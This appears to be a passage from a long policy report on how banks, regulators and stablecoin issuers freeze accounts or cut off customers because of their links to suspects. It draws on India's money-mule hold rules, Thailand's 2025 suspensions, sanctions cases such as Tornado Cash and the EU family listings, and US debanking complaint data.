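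| | Ministry's procedure, January 2026 | RBI's draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a hold | A victim's complaint and a money trail | An alert from the bank's monitoring system |
| What the bank holds | Normally the disputed sum | The payment, or the whole account as a last resort |
| Notice to the customer | No real requirement, according to Kushwaha | Immediate, with reasons and a contact |
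| Longest hold without an outside order | 90 days | 60 days |

Customers would have 20 days to explain the payment, and the bank would have ten days from receiving the explanation to decide whether to accept it. If the bank accepted it, it would have to release the money at once. If not, the police would have 30 days to order a longer hold. Without such an order, the bank would have to lift the hold on the 31st day, which is a major change from the Kochi case. A customer who replied on the first day would therefore wait up to 11 days if the bank accepted the explanation, and about six weeks if the bank rejected it and the police did not order a longer hold.

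RBI revised the draft in response to comments and issued the final rules on 27 November. They apply to six categories of banks from 1 July 2027, and banks may adopt them earlier, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The start date is three months later than the draft proposed and almost 11 months after the Supreme Court's order. webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) reports that the rules for payment banks cover "highly suspicious" transactions and extend to terrorist financing. The "highly suspicious" test may be stricter than the draft's.

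Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, calls the new rules "a transfer of judgement" because urban co-operative banks may now place holds on their own assessment. Gupta, who works on governance in that sector, asks whether all of these banks have the capacity to do this fairly. The concern is reasonable because assessing an explanation takes someone who can read invoices and knows what an honest business looks like. A bank that cannot spare such a person will find it easier to reject the explanation and pass the case to the police.

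### Thailand in September 2025

In September 2025, Thai authorities widened their tracing of stolen money to more of the accounts it had passed through. Banks suspended roughly 10,000 accounts in a week, including some belonging to traders who had only received a payment. As the news spread, merchants began refusing bank transfers and people withdrew cash.

The merchants were behaving sensibly. Suppose a food stall takes 200 transfers a day and only one transfer in 100,000 carries money that the authorities are tracing. Over a year, the stall receives 73,000 transfers, and the chance that at least one of them leads to a suspension is

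1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^73,000 ≈ 52 per cent

The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, but it shows how a tiny risk per payment becomes a large one for a busy shop. A customer who receives two transfers a month would face a risk of about 0.02 per cent a year.

Tracing therefore has the opposite effect from the averaging rule described earlier, under which shop A escaped a flag because its other customers diluted its link to the mule. With tracing, each additional customer is another way for stolen money to reach the seller. Sellers can't see where a buyer's money has been, so their only reliable protection is to ask for cash. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher objected that statistical evidence gives people no reason to behave honestly. In Thailand, the freezes led honest people to have a reason to avoid bank transfers, which also makes money harder for the police to trace.

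The Thai authorities promised to release innocent people's accounts within four hours, far faster than Indian procedures allow. That speed would matter a great deal to a stall that needs to buy ingredients for the next day. Keeping the promise depends on having enough staff to review cases and on people knowing whom to call.

A figure of three million frozen accounts also circulated. It cannot refer to the same events, because freezing that many accounts at 10,000 a week would take nearly six years. It is more likely a running total from Thailand's long campaign against mule accounts, most of which had nothing to do with the wider tracing. The weekly figure is a better guide to the scale of the September freezes.

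The authorities responded to the complaints by pointing out that they had cleared only about 10 per cent of the cases they had reviewed. They meant this as reassurance that most of the suspensions were right, but the reviewed cases may not represent the rest. If they reviewed 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts and cleared 100, the share of wrongful suspensions among the other 9,000 could be higher or lower. Innocent people may be more likely to ask for a review, which would make 10 per cent too high for the whole group. But some may not have known how to ask, or may have had no receipts for small transactions, which would make it too low.

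The outcome of a review also depends on what reviewers were checking. An honest stallholder who had sold lunch to a thief would fail if they checked whether stolen money had passed through the account, but would pass if they checked whether the holder had taken part in the fraud. The 10 per cent figure does not show which test they used, so it puts only very wide bounds on how many of the 10,000 were innocent.

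## Sanctions cases: names, wallets, owners and relatives

Banks and other firms that screen for sanctions must decide who is close enough to a listed person to block. They have blocked people because of a similar name, a payment, a share in a company or a family tie. Court rulings and incident reports explain how some of these blocks happened in far more detail than the Thai figures do. These sources can't show how common such blocks are, because a case only becomes public if someone learns why they were blocked and has the money or fame to contest the block publicly. None of the blocks described here is known to have come from a machine-learning model. The causes were name matching, fixed rules, court orders and decisions by officials, sometimes with the help of software that groups cryptocurrency addresses.

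### A name on a list

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The report included an alert that his name matched one on the list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her name.

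TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The bureau already knew this could produce false matches, because in 2010 a federal appeals court had ruled against it in the case of Sandra Cortez, whom it had matched with a Colombian woman on the sanctions list who was about 27 years younger.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar misleading alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders and other businesses during a seven-month period, and the Court accepted that this was a real injury, much like defamation. There was no evidence that anyone outside TransUnion had seen the alerts on the other 6,332. The majority compared their position to that of someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves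 in a desk drawer.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress had given consumers a right to accurate files and that TransUnion had violated it. He also pointed to the share of alerts (23 per cent) that had gone out in only seven months. Consumers whose alerts had not been sent therefore had good reason to worry.

Under the ruling, if Maria's bank gives her a high risk score because of her contact with Daniel and does nothing with it, she probably can't sue for damages in federal court. If the bank closes her account, or warns another bank that then turns her away, she has a concrete injury. She must still prove that the score caused it, which is hard because the bank isn't allowed to tell her whether it filed a suspicious activity report.

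Maria's problem would otherwise be quite different from Ramirez's. A false name match mistakes one person for another. Ramirez is not the listed man, and a date of birth is usually enough to prove that kind of mistake. Better identity data would have spared him. With a network inference, the bank has the right person and the link is often real. Maria did take Daniel's money, so neither proof of identity nor better identity data would help her. She has to show that the payment is not evidence of wrongdoing on her part, which takes invoices and someone willing to read them.

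### The Tornado Cash transfers

On 8 August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A mixer pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't tell whose money comes out. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including over $455 million for a North Korean hacking group.

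Anyone who puts money into Tornado Cash can send it to any Ethereum address, and the owner of that address can't refuse it. Within days of the sanctions, someone was using it to send small sums to famous people, including the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon and the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, presumably in protest. Povše and Hercog had warned in 2019 that a criminal could taint strangers' addresses in this way, which is known as dusting.

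Most reports put the amount at 0.1 ether, which would be about $190, but Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash 'Dust Attack'* gives 0.01 ether, or $19.25. The larger figure is almost certainly right. BlockTempo reproduces an alert in which the security company PeckShield counted over 600 recipients and traced the money to the Tornado Cash contract for deposits of exactly 0.1 ether. One recipient, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, gave the same figure in a post quoted in ForkLog's *Aave blocks Justin Sun's wallet amid Tornado Cash sanctions*. PeckShield had counted about 440 addresses a few days earlier, according to International Business Times, so the sender was still adding recipients.

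Sun wrote the post because the website of Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, had blocked him. The site used data from TRM Labs, a company that rates the risk of blockchain addresses. In a statement that The Block's *TRM Labs says Tornado Cash action is a 'new challenge'* (2022) dates to 15 August, TRM Labs explained that it reports three kinds of sanctions risk:

- ownership risk, if the address itself is on the list or belongs to someone who is
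- counterparty risk, if it has dealt directly with a listed address
- indirect risk, if money has passed between them through other addresses

The customer chooses which of these to request and which addresses to block. According to Blockworks, Aave agreed that TRM Labs' data had been correct and blamed its own website. The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022) reports that Aave had misconfigured its connection to the service and had since fixed it.

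So the two firms agree that the data correctly showed Sun had received money from a sanctioned address, and that the error was in Aave's settings, which turned this into a block. Neither firm names the setting. Most likely, the website blocked everyone with counterparty risk, although TRM Labs says such a site may choose to block only the sanctioned addresses themselves. The company adds that centralised exchanges, which usually check counterparties too, typically have staff who review the alerts. Websites like Aave's often run with hardly any human involvement.

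TRM Labs chose not to filter out suspected dusting, saying that its customers needed complete data and that regulators had given no guidance. It did offer a filter for contacts that predated the sanctions, which helped former users of the mixer but not people who were dusted after the sanctions.

A good filter would have been hard to design because a gift from a stranger and a withdrawal to one's own new wallet can look identical on the public ledger. Ignoring payments below $200 would have cleared all 600 wallets, but a launderer could then withdraw money 0.1 ether at a time. Ignoring incoming payments would also have cleared them, but a launderer's withdrawal from a mixer is an incoming payment too.

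The blocks did little damage because they affected only the website, so users could still reach the same lending service through another site, and Aave fixed the problem within days. Nobody reported how many of the 600 Aave had blocked.

### What the Treasury required

OFAC responded on 13 September 2022, conceding that the regulations would "technically" apply to dusting. Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* reproduces the answer. Americans who had received dust therefore had to report it as blocked property, and might need a licence to use it. Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds* reports that OFAC would not prioritise enforcement against those who reported late if the dust was their only connection with sanctions.

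This promise covered only late paperwork and did not permit anyone to spend the money. TRM Labs points out that a firm can face civil penalties for a sanctions violation it had no reason to know about, so a cautious firm could still reasonably prefer to block too much. But the duty to report applied to the 0.1 ether that had arrived, and the answer contained no instruction to shut out the recipient.

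An appeals court ruled on 26 November 2024 that programs nobody can alter are not "property" that the law allows OFAC to block, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues describe in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to a court in Texas. For more than two and a half years, firms had treated contact with the mixer as a sign of risk because of a listing that a court later found unlawful.

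Sometimes a payment is the reason a government sanctions someone. In 2026, an appeals court in Washington upheld sanctions on two German precious-metals traders and three affiliated companies, which had bought gold bars and other metals from Russian sellers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026), the court's reasoning extends the risk to downstream buyers and brokers outside Russia. The traders chose their suppliers, but a jeweller who bought the same gold from them would be two steps from Russia and might not know where it came from.

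### Stablecoins and pooled money

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can each blacklist an address so that the tokens in it can't move. This makes stablecoins easier to freeze than most cryptocurrency.

On 23 March 2026, Circle blacklisted 16 addresses because of a sealed civil case in New York. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026), published by a company that sells compliance tools, identifies casinos, currency brokers and payment processors among the owners. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, called the blacklisting possibly "the single most incompetent freeze" in over five years of investigations, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026). Because the case is sealed, outsiders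 can't check whether all the businesses were uninvolved.

There is less doubt about one address, which belonged to the DFINITY Foundation's bridge, a shared contract that people use to move tokens from one blockchain to another. Freezing it cut off everyone who used the bridge to withdraw USDC to Ethereum. A user reported on the foundation's forum, in *ckBridge Ethereum Address Blacklisted by Circle*, that withdrawals had been failing for more than 32 hours. AMLBot suspects that the plaintiffs' experts used clustering software, which linked the bridge to the case because a business involved in the case had moved money through it. This would be the hub problem described earlier, with a bridge in place of a supermarket. AMLBot's explanation is an informed guess, because nobody has published the analysis behind the freeze.

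Circle had reportedly released five of the 16 wallets by 28 March (Basu, 2026, *'Crypto's Sherlock' Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*).

Two months later, three investment funds sued Maxim Ermilov, creator of the cryptocurrency project Overnight Finance, accusing him of diverting more than $15 million. He denies they had any right to the money. About $12.5 million had gone into a contract run by Zama, a company whose software hides the balances of USDC holders. Zama was not a party to the suit, but its contract pooled all users' deposits at one address. On 29 May, a federal judge in California ordered Circle to block the USDC at that address, and Circle froze all 12,606,386 tokens, as The Block's *Court-ordered Circle freeze traps $12.6 million in Zama cUSDC contract* (2026) reports.

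Zama's chief executive said over 99 per cent of the pool came from the disputed deposit. If so, less than $126,000 belonged to other people, but all of them lost access to their money. The freeze treated the pool much as the poison rule treats a wallet. The plaintiffs knew the freeze might affect outsiders and told the court they were prepared to advance money to compensate them. The offer is unusual and sensible, though it depends on the outsiders coming forward.

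The judge had made the order without hearing the other side. He lifted it at the first hearing, on 1 June, after a lockout of about three days. In its own summary of the ruling, Zama (2026) says the court found the freeze unwarranted. The lawsuit against Ermilov continued, according to The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract*.

Zama has since promised that if Circle freezes one user's address, Zama's software will automatically freeze that user's hidden balance and leave the rest of the pool alone. This would protect the other depositors, but it would also repeat any mistake Circle made, since no one at Zama would check the freeze first.

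Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) says that the company freezes tokens only when the law compels it to, and that this protects holders from arbitrary interference. Both of its freezes followed court orders, so the requirement prevented neither. A court order gives third parties little protection if the judge has heard only from the person who wants the freeze. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* reports the opposite complaint from police, that Circle does too little for scam victims.

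Tether has been willing to move faster, and some of the holders whose funds it froze are suing. Riverstone, a Texas company, alleges that Tether improperly froze $44.7 million at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria, according to DL News. Two Thai businessmen are suing over $42.4 million that Tether froze on 30 October 2025. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* reports that the seizure warrant cited in their complaint is dated 19 February 2026, almost four months after the freeze. These allegations concern procedure, so even if the plaintiffs prove them, the money might still turn out to be linked to crime.

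AMLBot counts about 372 addresses ever blacklisted by Circle and more than 7,268 by Tether. Dividing the known mistakes by these totals would not give a reliable error rate. For Circle, five released wallets out of 372 would be 1.3 per cent, but Circle may have released a wallet for reasons other than innocence. Other mistakes may remain unknown, since the owner of a wrongly frozen wallet containing $300 is unlikely to hire a lawyer or attract ZachXBT's attention.

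### How reliable is wallet clustering?

Clustering software groups cryptocurrency addresses that appear to have the same owner. When one Bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, the best-known rule attributes them all to one person or firm, because the payer normally needs the secret keys to all of them. The rule fails when several people combine their payments into one transaction to protect their privacy. Other, looser rules use patterns of behaviour, or information about particular services from outside the blockchain.

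A clustering error resembles a false name match because the software attributes one person's wallet address to someone else. The error can then spread to other people, as a network inference does, because everyone who paid that address now seems to have dealt with a suspect.

The best-known legal test of this software came in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov for running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The government relied partly on Reactor, a tool made by Chainalysis. His lawyers called it "junk science" and argued that it had no peer review and no known error rate. Fortune (2024) reports that their expert, Jonelle Still of the rival firm CipherTrace, described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. A competitor has an interest in criticizing Chainalysis, but the lack of a standards body is important and easy to check.

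Judge Randolph Moss held hearings on the software's reliability and admitted the evidence. He observed that anyone could confirm or challenge a cluster by spending hours with a pencil and the public blockchain. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) says a known or potential error rate is only one of four flexible factors an American judge may consider. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes an official note to the 2023 change in the rules of evidence as saying that the judge should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

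A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024, and he was sentenced to 12 and a half years, according to L33tz and Baydakova. *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges who heard his appeal in Washington in May 2026 seemed unsure how to rule. The conviction does not prove that clusters are accurate in general, because a jury can be right about one man, on all the evidence in his case, even if the software makes mistakes about other people.

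Courts would also need to know which error rate they were being offered. Suppose the software is right 99.5 per cent of the time when it merges two groups of addresses, and it needs 200 merges to build a large cluster. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole cluster is correct is

0.995^200 ≈ 37 per cent

These figures are invented. Wrongly merging a single unused address into a cluster hardly matters, but wrongly merging a bridge or an exchange may make thousands of strangers appear to be part of the cluster. An average over all addresses would not show this difference.

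Sterlingov had lawyers, an expert and several hearings to challenge the clusters, but the people who used the DFINITY bridge had no chance to respond before the freeze. The pencil-and-paper check that reassured Judge Moss protects people only if someone does it before a freeze.

### Companies with listed owners

OFAC's 50 percent rule extends sanctions to companies that are not on its sanctions list. If one or more listed people together own at least 50 percent of a company, directly or indirectly, Americans must treat the company as blocked. The rule then applies to whatever that company owns.

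Suppose a listed man, Viktor, owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a bakery. The rule blocks the holding company because Viktor owns 50 per cent of it, and then blocks the bakery because a blocked company owns 50 per cent of it. Viktor's economic share of the bakery is only a quarter.

The table shows how the result depends on the shares at each tier.

| Viktor's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the bakery | Viktor's economic share of the bakery | Is the bakery blocked? |
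|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 49% | 100% | 49% | No |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | No |
| 100% | 30%, and another listed person owns 20% | 30% | Yes |

In the first row, people who are not on any list own three-quarters of the bakery's value, and they lose the use of it along with Viktor. In the second row, Viktor's stake is almost twice as large, but the bakery can trade freely. The rule has to be crude so that banks can apply it with simple arithmetic, though they still need to know who the owners are.

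The scoring methods described earlier reduce suspicion with every step, but the 50 percent rule applies in full all the way down a chain of ownership. If Viktor owned half of the first of five companies, and each company owned half of the next, his economic share of the last would be about 3 per cent, and the rule would still block it. The rule follows only ownership, so it doesn't block the bakery's suppliers, customers and staff, although they may find it difficult to get paid.

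Most mistakes come from the ownership records. A bank may rely on an old register and block a company that Viktor has sold, or miss one that he holds through a friend. OFAC's rule counts ownership, not control, so a company is not automatically blocked if a listed person runs it but owns only 49 per cent. British and EU rules can also count control. This closes the loophole, but banks then have to judge who really runs a company instead of just adding up shares.

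The US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for export controls on 29 September 2025. Its restrictions on selling technology to listed foreign firms had not applied automatically to legally separate subsidiaries. The new affiliates rule extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed firms. An exporter who knew that a buyer had a listed owner but not the size of the stake had to find out or obtain a licence, so unclear ownership records put the buyer at a disadvantage.

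The rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, the department suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. The rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless the government acted again, so an exporter needs to check for an extension before relying on the older, narrower position.

### Sons, mothers and wives

Ownership rules give a listed person a reason to put assets in someone else's name, and a relative is the obvious choice. If governments could never sanction relatives, a listed person could avoid the rules by transferring assets to one. In March 2022, the Russian businessman Andrey Melnichenko gave up his interest in the fertiliser company EuroChem just before the EU listed him, and his wife Aleksandra became the beneficiary of the trust that held it. The EU listed her in June.

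The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled on the limits of this argument. EU sanctions on Myanmar's military government listed people who benefited from its economic policies, along with their families. One listed relative was Pye Phyo Tay Za, the son of a prominent businessman. He was a teenager when the EU first listed him and 25 when the court decided his appeal.

In *Tay Za v Council* (2012), the court annulled EU sanctions against a businessman's son whose connection to the government ran through his father. It accepted that sanctions against a country could extend to people associated with its rulers, possibly including leading businessmen. But the EU could not presume that these businessmen's children also benefited from the government's policies. It needed precise, concrete evidence about the son himself.

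Later judgments have mostly depended on what the relative did. The EU listed Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, partly because of her interests in his companies. The EU's General Court annulled the listing in 2023. She had once owned one of the companies, but the EU couldn't show that she still did, which left only their family relationship. The racing driver Nikita Mazepin won his case in 2024. A company connected with his father had sponsored his Formula One team, but the sponsorship had ended, and the court found no sufficient association beyond the family relationship.

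The Pumpyanskiy family's cases show the distinction. Dmitry Pumpyanskiy was a Russian industrialist, his wife Galina led a charitable foundation connected with his business group, and their son Alexander had been an executive in the group. In 2023, the General Court upheld Galina's listing because of her role at the foundation but annulled Alexander's because he had left his post. Thomson's test gives a similar answer, because a shared interest would explain why someone keeps a position in a relative's organisation but not who their parents are.

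Governments can also change the listing criteria to cover relatives. The EU's sanctions on Syria made membership of the Assad or Makhlouf families a sufficient ground for listing, unless there was enough information that the person had no link with the government. The Court of Justice upheld listings of members of the Makhlouf family on this basis in 2020. In June 2023, the EU amended its sanctions on Russia to cover immediate family members who benefit from leading businesspeople.

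The Russian wording still requires a benefit, but this is easy to show within a family, since almost any child of a rich man has benefited from him. The Syrian approach goes further by making the relative show that there is no link, which is hard to document. This approach makes more sense for a family that holds much of a state's power and wealth than it would for businesspeople in general.

Governments also give reasons other than hidden assets for sanctioning associates. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court upheld by four votes to one the freeze on the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman whom the government had listed for his association with his friend Roman Abramovich and for his directorship of a Russian steel and mining company. The government argued that such listings put pressure on people close to Russia's leaders and deter others from doing business there. On that reasoning,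 a freeze can be useful even if the person is not hiding assets for anyone. Lord Leggatt, who dissented, did not think the government had shown that freezing Shvidler's assets would achieve enough to justify its effect on him.

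## Account closures: complaints, surveys and official reviews

The EU and Britain must state their reasons when they sanction someone, and a court can review those reasons, but a bank that closes an ordinary account often gives no reason that an outsider could check. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* reports that the United States has no reliable total of closures, because neither banks nor regulators track or report how many accounts banks close or why. Anyone studying closures has had to rely on complaints, surveys and whatever regulators find in bank files.

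### What American complaint data count

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US agency that takes complaints about banks and other financial firms. Its public complaint database is the main American source on account closures, but people have drawn very different numbers from it.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats' staff | Three years to early 2025 | Complaints that a firm had improperly closed an account | 8,056 |
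| Senate Democrats' staff | Same three years | Complaints about being unable to open an account | 3,899 |
| Reuters | 2012 to August 2025 | Closure complaints with a detailed description | 8,361 |
| American Banker | "Recent months" to June 2026 | Consumers who abruptly lost an account | Over 20,000 |

The first two rows come from the Senate Banking Committee Minority Staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025). The Reuters figure is close to the first row only by coincidence, since it covers 13 years but leaves out complaints without a description. An early 2025 American Banker article, citing an analysis by the consulting firm McCarthy Hatch, puts the annual number "in the hundreds", while the Senate staff's count works out to about 2,700 a year. The most likely explanation is that one analysis used the database's own categories and the other searched for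 phrases such as "account closed".

The Senate staff and Asaf Buchner, the head of McCarthy Hatch, agree that most people who lose an account never complain to the bureau, but their estimates of how many people are affected differ widely. Buchner suggests ten closures for every complaint, which would mean about 81,000 closures based on the staff's figure of 8,056 complaints. The staff write that the problem could affect millions. If that means millions of closures, fewer than one in 100 of those customers complained. Neither side has measured the complaint rate, so both estimates are guesses.

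The Senate memo also attributes more than half of all the complaints to the four largest banks. In its own figures, they account for 52 per cent of complaints about closures, but 48 per cent when complaints about refusals to open an account are included. These banks also have a very large share of the country's customers, so their share of complaints doesn't show that they close accounts more readily than other banks. Chime, an online payments and banking company, has far fewer customers than JPMorgan Chase but drew 451 closure complaints, almost a third as many.

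The complaints are much better evidence of how closures affect customers. Many customers waited 30 to 60 days for their own money. One wrote that the delay would lead to eviction, and another, a student, was still waiting after four months for $4,500 meant for rent and tuition. Hundreds complained that the bank would not explain its decision. The complaints give only the customer's side, and fraudsters can complain too, but the same details recur in complaints about many banks.

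Some complaints are detailed enough to suggest a cause, which is usually not a link to a suspect. A Wells Fargo customer lost an account over a balance of about $210, after paying roughly $1,500 in overdraft fees that year. Another had been hacked. A Discover customer deposited an employer's cheque and moved the money to another bank as soon as it cleared, and an agent said that this could set off fraud detection. That rule concerns the customer's own behaviour, though the customer had apparently done nothing wrong.

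In one South Carolina case, Bank of America closed ten accounts at once, including the customer's personal and business accounts and one for a student or minor. The link between the accounts clearly mattered, because ten separate suspicions are hard to imagine. But that link was shared ownership, and nobody outside the bank knows what started the closures. The customer worried most about paying her employees, who had no connection with the dispute.

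### The rise in 2026 and the immigration explanation

*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Its chart shows CFPB complaint data, so the figure probably includes only people who complained. It is still several times the Senate staff's total for a whole year.

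Part of the rise may come from growth in complaints of all kinds. The bureau received about 352,400 in 2019 and 1,657,600 in 2023 (CFPB, 2026). *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the number reached 6.6 million in 2025, double the year before, and that the bureau blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers.

If closure complaints had grown at the same rate as total complaints since 2023, they would have risen from 2,700 a year to about 10,700, still well short of 20,000 in a few months. Credit repair firms also earn money by disputing entries on credit reports, so they have little reason to file complaints about closed accounts. A real increase in closures therefore seems likely, but its size is very uncertain because the two counts may have used different definitions.

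The experts in Berry's article believe that banks are responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies, and there is some support for this. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Attack on Immigrant Banking and Credit* reports that an executive order of 19 May directed federal agencies to take several steps affecting immigrants' access to banking and credit, and that agency statements followed on 5 and 8 June. Three regulators warned banks about serving people who are not authorised to work in the country. A July article from the Cato Institute describes this as pressure to cut off anyone suspected of being an undocumented immigrant.

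Neither the order nor the agency statements can explain closures earlier in the year. The order made no immediate change, as NCLC points out, and the statements came less than three weeks before Berry's article appeared on 24 June. Banks may have anticipated the order and the statements or reacted to the political climate, but that is harder to show. A bank's question about citizenship does not prove much either. Bank of America told The Nation, for *Why Is Bank of America Asking Clients About Their Citizenship?*, that it had asked customers about citizenship for nearly a decade and did not consider it when opening accounts.

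The biggest problem is that the public database does not identify the people who complain. An analyst can't tell which of the 20,000 are immigrants unless they mention it, so the explanation is an inference from timing and context. A proper test would compare closure rates for citizens and non-citizens with similar accounts at the same bank, before and after the policy changed. Even a rough test became harder in August, when the bureau stopped publishing consumers' written descriptions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). The bureau argued that the descriptions were unverified and often misleading.

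If the experts are right, this would be a blanket policy towards a group, and explaining it would not require a payment link or a learned model.

### Political and religious bias

In August 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to investigate banks that drop customers for their political or religious beliefs. Reuters then searched the 8,361 detailed closure complaints for the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" and "Christian", and found them in only 35, or 0.4 per cent. None of the 35 offered proof, according to the Reuters review, which Insurance Journal published as *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025).

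This is decent evidence that few customers blame politics, but the search was narrow. It would have missed a complaint about a mosque's account unless the writer also used the word "religion". It would also have missed a complaint that mentioned only Trump or guns. Brian Knight, a lawyer at the Christian legal group Alliance Defending Freedom, objects that customers can't cite a motive the bank has hidden from them. The same objection applies to any other hidden reason, including a link to a suspect.

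The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, could look for motives in the banks' own files. It examined nine large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Wells Fargo, for the period from 2020 to September 2025. It reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents (some 420,000 pages) from the banks, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The OCC found that all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to customers losing services over their beliefs or lawful business, including restrictions on sectors such as coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

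The individual cases are more revealing. As Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, reports:

- PNC refused a media company a line of credit in 2021 after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners.
- Capital One turned away organisations supporting abortion rights, a gun rights organisation, and a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats.
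- JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics.
- Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, though the risk to the bank's reputation had hardly changed.

The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, calls the agency's findings "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. They show that politics entered some decisions, because a PNC employee said so in writing. But the OCC was looking for such cases under a presidential order and did not draw a random sample. It acknowledges that it could not measure how common they were, and that not every case established that politics had caused a refusal. TD Bank, for instance, had worried about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it didn't qualify.

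Two of these cases do involve association. PNC judged a company by its owners' opinions, and the education group's sister organisation had endorsed a party. This differs from association through a payment to a mule, because the banks were worried about embarrassment rather than crime. People made these decisions under vague policies, and none of the cases Brown lists involved a risk model. Most were also refusals of credit or commercial services to organisations, so they explain little about why a household would lose its current account.

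In its preliminary findings of December 2025, the OCC (2025) said it was also looking for cases where banks had worked with law enforcement to monitor people whose transactions were "commonly associated with certain political views". Such monitoring could put someone under suspicion for making a purchase that people with those views also make. Brown mentions no such case among the October findings.

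The OCC review and the Reuters count conflict less than the political argument about them suggests. The retailer that JPMorgan declined would not have known what was in the bank's records, so it might never have filed a complaint that mentioned politics. But a few documented cases can't establish that politics explains more than a small share of closures.

### Government pressure, cost and suspicion

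Anthony, of the Cato Institute, sorts closures into four types in the paper cited in the first section. Governmental debanking happens when the state pressures a bank to drop a customer, directly or by making the customer too expensive to serve. Operational debanking is the bank's own business decision, for example after repeated overdrafts. Political and religious debanking are closures made solely because of a customer's politics or faith.

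Anthony concludes that most debanking is governmental. In some cases, officials have pressured banks directly. In 2015, the OCC told a bank to close the accounts of firms sending money to Somalia unless it could be reasonably sure where the money came from and how customers used it. The bank found the extra monitoring too expensive and closed the accounts. During Operation Choke Point, which began as a Justice Department campaign against fraudulent businesses, officials pressured banks about their dealings with payday lenders, pawn shops and gun shops. At one point the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation named 30 categories of business as potential risks to a bank's reputation.

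The general conclusion is weaker because it rests on publicly known cases, not a count of closures. It also depends a good deal on Anthony's definition of a governmental closure, which covers any closure caused by AML costs, even when the bank reacted more strongly than the rules required. Under that definition, almost every closure that begins with a suspicious payment counts as governmental.

Maria's bank might file two reports about payments from Daniel's circle, decide that reviewing her account costs more than it earns, and close it. Anthony would call this closure governmental, because the law created the cost. The bank would call it a commercial decision, and an investigator might call it a reasonable response to suspicion. All of them could be right, and Maria would still have lost her account because of whom she dealt with. The typology classifies closures by who is responsible,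 so it can't separate those based on a customer's own conduct from those based on a link to someone else.

Anthony's scepticism about apparent bias is useful, however. Michael Knowles, a conservative commentator, stopped receiving payments and concluded that someone had decided his opinions were illegal. A day later, he blamed a government administrative error. In 2023, Bank of America closed a group of accounts connected with Indigenous Advance Ministries, a Christian charity working in Uganda. Its supporters alleged religious discrimination, but one of the accounts turned out to serve a debt-collection agency in Uganda that the bank had not been told about. Debt collection is a plausible reason to review that account, and the others seem to have been closed because they were connected with it.

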